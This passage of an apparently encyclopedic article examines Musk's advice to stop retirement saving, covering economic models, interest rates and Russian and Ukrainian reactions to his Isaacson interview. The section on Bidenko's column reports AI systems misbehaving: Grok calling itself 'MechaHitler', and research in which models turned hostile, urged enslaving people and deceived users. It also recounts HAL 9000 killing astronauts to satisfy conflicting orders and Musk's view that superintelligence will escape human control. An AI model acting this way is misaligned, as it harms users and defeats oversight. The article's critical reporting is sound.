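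Maresca calls the 80 percent figure extreme, and the model leaves out too much of what limits real saving for the figure to be taken literally. It assumes that all households start with the same wealth and that AI replaces every worker at once. The model is also discouraging for anyone who follows Value Research's advice, because when every household saves more to get ahead of the others, none succeeds, and they all give up spending without gaining a larger share. Still, if only one household stopped, it would fall behind.

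The kind of asset matters too. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which AI can automate most human labour and growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent a year. Contrary to the simple prediction that faster growth raises interest rates, the return on safe assets falls to near zero, while the extra return that investors expect from shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. In such an economy, savings kept in a bank would earn almost nothing, while a shareholder could do very well. But the extra return is that large because shares carry a serious risk, and some investors would lose badly.

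Shares would not protect workers completely even if AI companies prospered. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) points out that households can buy only the AI companies listed on the stock market, while founders and other insiders hold the rest. In that model, a household's spending is its share of the economy's total:

household spending = share × total spending

If total spending triples while a household's share of it falls by two thirds, the household is no better off. Owning stocks can offset only some of that fall, because most families' main asset is their ability to work, which they cannot sell in advance.

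Competition could also keep profits down. Varghese noted that if rival companies use the same AI and cut their prices, customers may gain more than shareholders. That would be good for everyone, including people who never saved, and it is one of the more believable ways the future Musk describes could come about. A saver doesn't know which of these things will happen, which is a reason to own a broad fund rather than shares in one or two AI companies.

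For most people, the harder problem is having too little to invest. Replacing a $50,000 wage by withdrawing 4 percent a year takes $1.25 million in shares, more than fourteen times the median balance of $87,000. Owning shares is a sensible response to Musk's forecast, but a worker with an ordinary pension account could not live on it if wages disappeared, and someone with no account would have nothing.

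### Whether people have cut their saving

Soares clearly stopped saving because of AI, though he did so out of fear. @battleangelviv joked about spending more freely because of abundance, which is poor evidence of how people manage their pensions.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that emergency savings have fallen since their 2021 peak, partly because of inflation and weak wage growth. The peak came years before Musk told anyone not to save, so the decline is not a sign of his influence. A drop in pension contributions after October would be hard to interpret, because inflation and weak wage growth could also contribute to it. Researchers would need to ask people why they had cut back, and compare those who expect abundance with similar people who don't.

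Even people who believe Musk may be slow to stop saving. Many American employers automatically enrol workers in a pension plan and deduct contributions from each pay cheque until the worker opts out. Plenty of people who think money will be worthless by 2036 are probably still contributing because they have never changed the setting.

Interest rates are indirect evidence about savers as a whole. In 2023, Chow and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that markets either did not expect transformative AI within that time or were badly underestimating it. Government borrowing costs have risen since then, and the ten-year rate was 5.24 percent on 1 October, before adjusting for inflation. That is still far below the 30-year rates of about 12 percent that Maresca's model produces when households compete for AI labour.

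The rise could reflect expectations about AI, but also inflation or the government's large deficit. If *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* is right, rates could stay low even while investors expected an AI boom, so rates would be a poor guide to what savers believe. Maresca took his dates for AI's arrival from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the prediction site Metaculus. He noted that the average household probably doesn't share such beliefs and expects the economy to carry on much as it is.

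## Ukrainian and Russian commentary, October and November

On 20 October, nine days before the post, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported Musk's view that ordinary financial saving would no longer make practical sense. Its story, *Маск заявил, что традиционные деньги в будущем потеряют значение* (2026) ("Musk said traditional money will lose its importance in the future"), was about the Isaacson interview, a long conversation between Musk and his biographer. Russian and Ukrainian commentators said much more about that interview than about the post. News summaries have since listed at least one of their columns about the interview as a reaction to the post.

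### The Isaacson interview

The interview appeared on the podcast *The Builders*. Kuznetsova (2026) reported in the newspaper Kommersant, in an article titled *ИИ без гроша в кармане* ("AI without a penny in its pocket"), that the two men had recorded it in early August, about two weeks after *The Economist* released the interview in which Musk said money wouldn't matter in 2036. His podcast remarks were therefore more than two months old when they were reported on 20 October, so their appearance shortly before the 29 October post doesn't mean he had become more insistent that month.

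InternetUA's *Без грошей і роботи* (2026) ("Without money or work"), a long Ukrainian summary, reports an estimate relevant to savers. Musk thinks superintelligence confined to screens would enlarge the world economy by at most 20 to 30 percent, or about $30 trillion a year. He compared such an AI to dolphins and whales, which are highly intelligent but can change little around them because they have no hands. With robot bodies that could build things, run experiments and work on the Moon, AI might make the economy a million times larger.

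If everyone shared equally in a 30 percent gain, someone living on $50,000 a year would have $65,000, which would be welcome but no reason to close a pension account. The "super intelligent abundance" of the October post therefore depends mostly on robots. For a saver, what robots can do and at what price are better signs of it than how clever chatbots become.

Growth on that scale also takes time. If the economy grows at a steady yearly rate g, the number of years it needs to become N times as large is:

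years = ln(N) / ln(1 + g)

| Size compared with today | At 3% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 times | 81 years | 9 years |
| 100 times | 156 years | 18 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 467 years | 53 years |

The first row shows the 1,000 percent rise Musk used as an example in July. Growth of 30 percent a year would produce that rise by about 2036, the date Musk gave, but no large economy has ever sustained that rate. He gave no date for the millionfold economy, and abundance wouldn't require an economy that large. Much of it would be in space, where it would do little to help a pensioner pay rent.

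### Money measured in kilowatts

RIA Novosti reported Musk as saying that currency would still exist but that people would measure it in basic physical quantities, naming power, kilowatts, mass and energy. Voronin (2026) recalled in *Маск предрек неважность денег* ("Musk foretold the unimportance of money"), a report for the Russian news site Lenta.ru, that Musk had told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that money might disappear or that people might measure it in watts.

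Economists usually describe three uses of money: stating prices, paying for things and storing value for later. In the interview, Musk was mainly describing a new way to state prices, while his October post was about storing value. The two claims are separate, since people could state every price in units of energy and still want to save.

Energy would suit savers better than power. Power is the rate at which energy flows, so a kilowatt is more like a wage. A kilowatt-hour, the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour, is more like a sum in the bank. Suppose robots can build a house for 200,000 kilowatt-hours and the state pays everyone 2,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Someone who has saved 200,000 can order the house today, while someone with no savings would have to put aside the whole payment for more than eight years.

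A currency of this kind would be useful only if energy and materials were still scarce enough to ration. Yet Kuznetsova reported that Musk also predicted in the interview that everyone could get whatever they wanted, which is hard to reconcile with such scarcity. If energy stays scarce, people have a reason to own power stations, mines or shares in them. Musk's idea also leaves open what would happen to savings in dollars. When Germany replaced the mark with the euro, savers received one euro for every 1.95583 marks, so a change of currency need not cost savers anything.

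Money can also lose its importance through inflation rather than abundance. Russian consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, and many families in Russia and Ukraine lost their Soviet-era savings. Older readers in both countries had good reason to ask which of the two Musk meant.

### Altman's disagreement

Within a day, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected the forecast Musk had made in the interview. Musk had not yet written the post. Altman told TMZ DC, the Washington branch of the American tabloid TMZ, that he hoped for far greater prosperity and real abundance, with lower prices, but was completely confident that money would still matter in ten years. Voronin reported the comment on 21 October in *С Маском не согласились по поводу потери деньгами значимости* ("Musk meets disagreement over money losing its importance"). The Moscow radio station Business FM reported both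 Musk's prediction and Altman's disagreement the same day.

Altman's ten years end in 2036, the year Musk named. Like Vinod Khosla, Altman expects AI to create great wealth and has a commercial interest in saying so, which makes his doubt about money more telling. He is also Musk's rival and fought him in court this year over OpenAI's future, so he had little reason to be generous.

His main fears included the concentration of wealth and power, and he saw many reasons to think AI would not magically cure inequality. Musk had partly answered this in the interview. According to RIA Novosti, he said that people confuse the allocation of resources with personal consumption, which soon reaches a limit, since a man with a trillion dollars can't eat a million dinners. Most of his fortune consists of companies, and owning them lets him decide what thousands of people and machines will make.

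This is a good point about luxury, but it strengthens Altman's worry about power. If robots gave everyone a comfortable life, Musk would differ from a retired teacher only in being able to direct the robots. She might not envy his lifestyle, but she would depend on decisions made by people like him.

InternetUA also reported Musk's reply to that. He said the rich would not control AI because it would control itself, and that humans could not manage something thousands or millions of times more intelligent than they are. He didn't expect it to enslave anyone. He thought superintelligence would most likely leave humanity alone, just as people don't micromanage chimpanzees in the jungle.

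The comparison with chimpanzees fits badly with abundance, because people who leave chimpanzees alone don't give them houses and medical care. For Musk's promise to savers to come true, superintelligence would have to keep working for people and share what it makes with those who own nothing. He suggested that a curious AI would want humanity to flourish because a universe with people on many planets is more interesting. Perhaps it would, but an AI could find people interesting without making them rich. If nobody controls the machines, no parliament can guarantee a universal high income, because it would depend on the machines' goodwill.

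### Baboshkina on who would own the output

On 21 October, the Russian commentary site Aktualnye Kommentarii asked the economist Anastasia Baboshkina, an associate professor at the Financial University under the Russian government, who would own the automated companies and distribute what they made. She answered that the owners would receive the income. She expected inequality to grow, citing International Monetary Fund calculations that AI would raise both world output and income inequality by 2030. The interview, Baboshkina (2026), *Экономика будущего по Маску* ("The economy of the future according to Musk"), states more plainly the objection about distribution that Sanders and others had raised since December.

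She also said that AI might alter, downgrade or abolish about 40 percent of the world's jobs. An accountant whose work changes may earn and save more, while one whose job disappears may have to live on savings at 50. The 40 percent figure does not show how many people would lose their jobs.

Baboshkina distinguished the technology of payment from the purpose of money. AI may automate payments and household budgets, but she thought money would survive in digital form, built into the platforms people use. She found it very hard to imagine energy, power and mass replacing it.

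She could picture it happening only if a minority managed the robots and most people worked at generating energy and building computing capacity to earn access to goods. People who did more work, or more inventive work, would receive more, and those who didn't work would get a minimum.

This is almost the reverse of Musk's future, in which work is a hobby. It is also hard to reconcile with his premise, because robots that can do every job could build power stations and data centres too. Retired people would receive the minimum she describes, but it is closer to a basic income than to Musk's universal high income. In her energy-based economy, whether they lived above that minimum would depend on their savings.

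### Kommersant on Musk's own fortune

Kuznetsova's article for Kommersant covered Musk's finances in more detail than most Russian coverage. She reported that on Isaacson's podcast he had repeated his call to give up pension saving over the next 10 to 20 years. She may have taken this remark from his January podcast, where he gave the same time span. InternetUA's much longer summary of the Isaacson conversation does not include the call, only the claim that accumulating capital would lose its meaning. If Kuznetsova's report is correct, Musk gave savers this advice on Isaacson's podcast nearly three months before the post.

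She also reported an answer Musk had given to the charge of hypocrisy before anyone made it about the post. He had told Isaacson that most of his wealth was in SpaceX and Tesla, and that he kept such large holdings for control and votes, not to accumulate money. This supports the more generous explanation of why he keeps his shares, though he could control SpaceX with far fewer.

Musk said his descendants would own only a tiny part of today's fortune after a few generations, if money still had any value, which he doubted. He plans to leave money to his foundation for space travel, basic science and renewable energy. He is 55 and will probably still be alive in 2036, by which time he expects money to have stopped mattering, so the foundation would inherit too late to use it. The plan makes more sense if he expects shares to keep their value longer than cash, or if he isn't sure of the date.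 If he isn't sure, savers can take the same precaution and keep saving.

Kuznetsova recalled that in late July Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, had asked on X why Musk didn't commit to giving his whole fortune to charity by 2036 if money would not matter then. Musk replied that he was about to do something like that.

Acemoglu had found a neat test, because Musk would lose almost nothing by keeping the promise if his forecast were right. Kuznetsova connected the reply with Musk's October promise of a SpaceX share for every American child. That gift was worth about 1 percent of his wealth. If he keeps his later promise to repeat it every year, ten gifts of 72 million shares each by the end of 2036 will use up about 15 percent of his SpaceX holding, which is a lot of money but far less than Acemoglu asked for.

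### Reports of the October post

SecurityLab, a Russian information security site, reported the post on 30 October and wrote in its headline that Musk had "buried" pension saving. Antipov's article was more careful than the headline. He cited experts who said that the forecast depended on government decisions, how income was redistributed and society's ability to get through the upheaval in work, as well as on what AI could do. He also noted that Musk had admitted in July that very powerful AI carried risks and could cause serious disruption on the way.

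Musk expects AI to displace people who work with computers and phones first, and robots to reach physical jobs gradually. A translator might therefore lose her wage years before robots had made housing or care cheap. She would need savings most during those years, and she would have less time to build them than a plumber of the same age.

In Ukraine, Finance.ua published its report on 2 November, crediting the technology site Highload. InternetUA ran almost the same text that evening but credited businessua.com. Both rely on Futurism for the January remark and for the doubt about whether Musk keeps his promises, but leave out its accusation of hypocrisy. Finance.ua also kept the words "earlier this month" for the share promise, although Musk had made it in October. The two reports are therefore best treated as one account, and their agreement is not extra evidence of what Musk meant.

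Both sites wrongly reported that Musk had supported Ray Dalio's post about the Trump accounts in December 2025. He had told Dalio that nobody would need to save, which undercut the reason for putting money into the accounts.

Neither site quoted a Ukrainian economist or pension adviser, though Musk's advice is even riskier for savers outside the United States. Musk has spoken of cheques from the US Treasury and shares for American children. A worker in Kyiv or Moscow who stopped saving would be relying on a payment that no government had promised, and would not qualify for the American one.

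### Bidenko's column

Artem Bidenko, a Ukrainian specialist in marketing and political communication, also published a column on 2 November, in the magazine Focus. Bidenko (2026), *Маск — наивный миллиардер или просто считает нас всех идиотами?* ("Is Musk a naive billionaire, or does he just think we are all idiots?"), is about the Isaacson interview and the control of AI, and does not mention saving. Summaries have grouped it with reactions to the post, possibly because of its date.

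Bidenko began with Musk's plan for living with AI that people can't control. He said Musk hopes superintelligence will be kind and wants people to write less online about the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, and more about AI that looks after people. Bidenko mocked this as a reminder to say "please", "thank you" and "my digital master".

Bidenko thought Musk was pretending to be a simpleton. In the interview, Musk called his time in politics a mistake and agreed that the Oval Office had gone to his head a little. He had also let Anthropic, a competitor, use his supercomputer. But Bidenko wrote that Musk owns an AI company and must know how AI systems can go wrong.

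As examples, Bidenko said that in July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and that the newer Grok 4 looked up what Musk had written before answering controversial questions. He also mentioned research in which popular models, trained only on scientific facts and programming, began to behave as if their character had changed. The models wrote that AI should enslave people, gave harmful advice and deceived users, even when the questions had nothing to do with code.

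The two Grok examples support his view that a chatbot's developer has far more influence over its behaviour than its users do. Users cannot stop Grok from consulting Musk's opinions, however politely they treat it.

He described the research loosely, naming no study and not explaining what was in the training material, which makes a great difference. It would be very strange for a model to turn hostile after learning correct facts and sound code. The change would be easier to understand if the code contained hidden security holes, because the model might have learned to harm the people it was helping and then done the same in other subjects.

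The example also supports Musk's advice about the Terminator more than Bidenko seems to have noticed. If a narrow set of lessons can change a model's whole character, the stories it learns from may matter too, and the advice is less silly than it sounds. But users can do little to act on it, because a kind story of 2,000 words would be one part in five billion of a ten-trillion-word training set. Developers choose which texts to use and how much weight to give them, so most of the responsibility falls on them, as Bidenko wanted.

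Bidenko went too far when he accused Musk of putting all the responsibility on ordinary users. InternetUA reported that Musk also said the people who build AI should not force it to lie or believe contradictory things, and should make it curious. He used the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to hide the monolith from them. In Musk's telling, it decides that delivering them dead would satisfy both orders.

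Novye Vedomosti reported on 22 October, in *Маск предложил разработчикам ИИ проверять модели друг друга* ("Musk proposed that AI developers check each other's models"), that Musk also wanted the leading AI developers to meet every week and give competitors access to new models about a week before release. He thought setting up a regulator and writing rules might take too long. If a rival found that a model would explain how to make a nuclear weapon, the model's developer could fix the problem before release.

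Bidenko objected that having AI companies supervise one another mainly suits the developers. SpaceX has gone public, rents computing power to Anthropic and, by his account, has bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, so it must convince investors that its AI is safe. Supervision by other AI companies would be easier to live with than supervision by the state. That is a reason to be suspicious of the plan, but it could still be a good one, because rivals have the skill to find faults in a model and a commercial reason to look hard for them.

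They also have reasons to go easy on each other. Suppose two companies each expect to lose $500 million if the other's objections delay a release by a month. Both can avoid that loss by overlooking each other's less obvious faults, and nobody in the meeting represents the people those faults would harm. A regulator could order a delay, but under Musk's plan, as these reports describe it, a developer could apparently ignore a warning.

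Bidenko's best evidence against the weekly calls came from Musk. When Isaacson asked whether he could discuss things with Altman, Musk answered, in Bidenko's version, that Altman was so treacherous it was crazy. But OpenAI would have to be in any such group, and Musk would have to give it his unreleased models.

The checks would also address a smaller danger than the one Musk described. A week of testing might show that a model helps people build weapons, but it couldn't make a system controllable if, as Musk believes, nobody will be able to control it.

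### Kovalev and the word "premature"

According to news summaries, Andrey Kovalev considers a universal income premature. RuNews24 identified him in June as the head of the All-Russian Movement of Entrepreneurs. The date, outlet and reasons for the remark are unknown. It is also unclear whether he was responding to the October post, the interview or something earlier, so the remark cannot be counted as a reaction to the post.

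Someone who calls a universal income premature disputes the timing, but not the goal. Brian Hamilton's objection was different, because he thought the payments themselves would do harm.

Disputes about timing can matter as much to a saver as disputes about the goal. If a universal high income began in 2050 rather than 2036, someone who stopped work in 2033 would have to live on savings and a pension for seventeen years instead of three.
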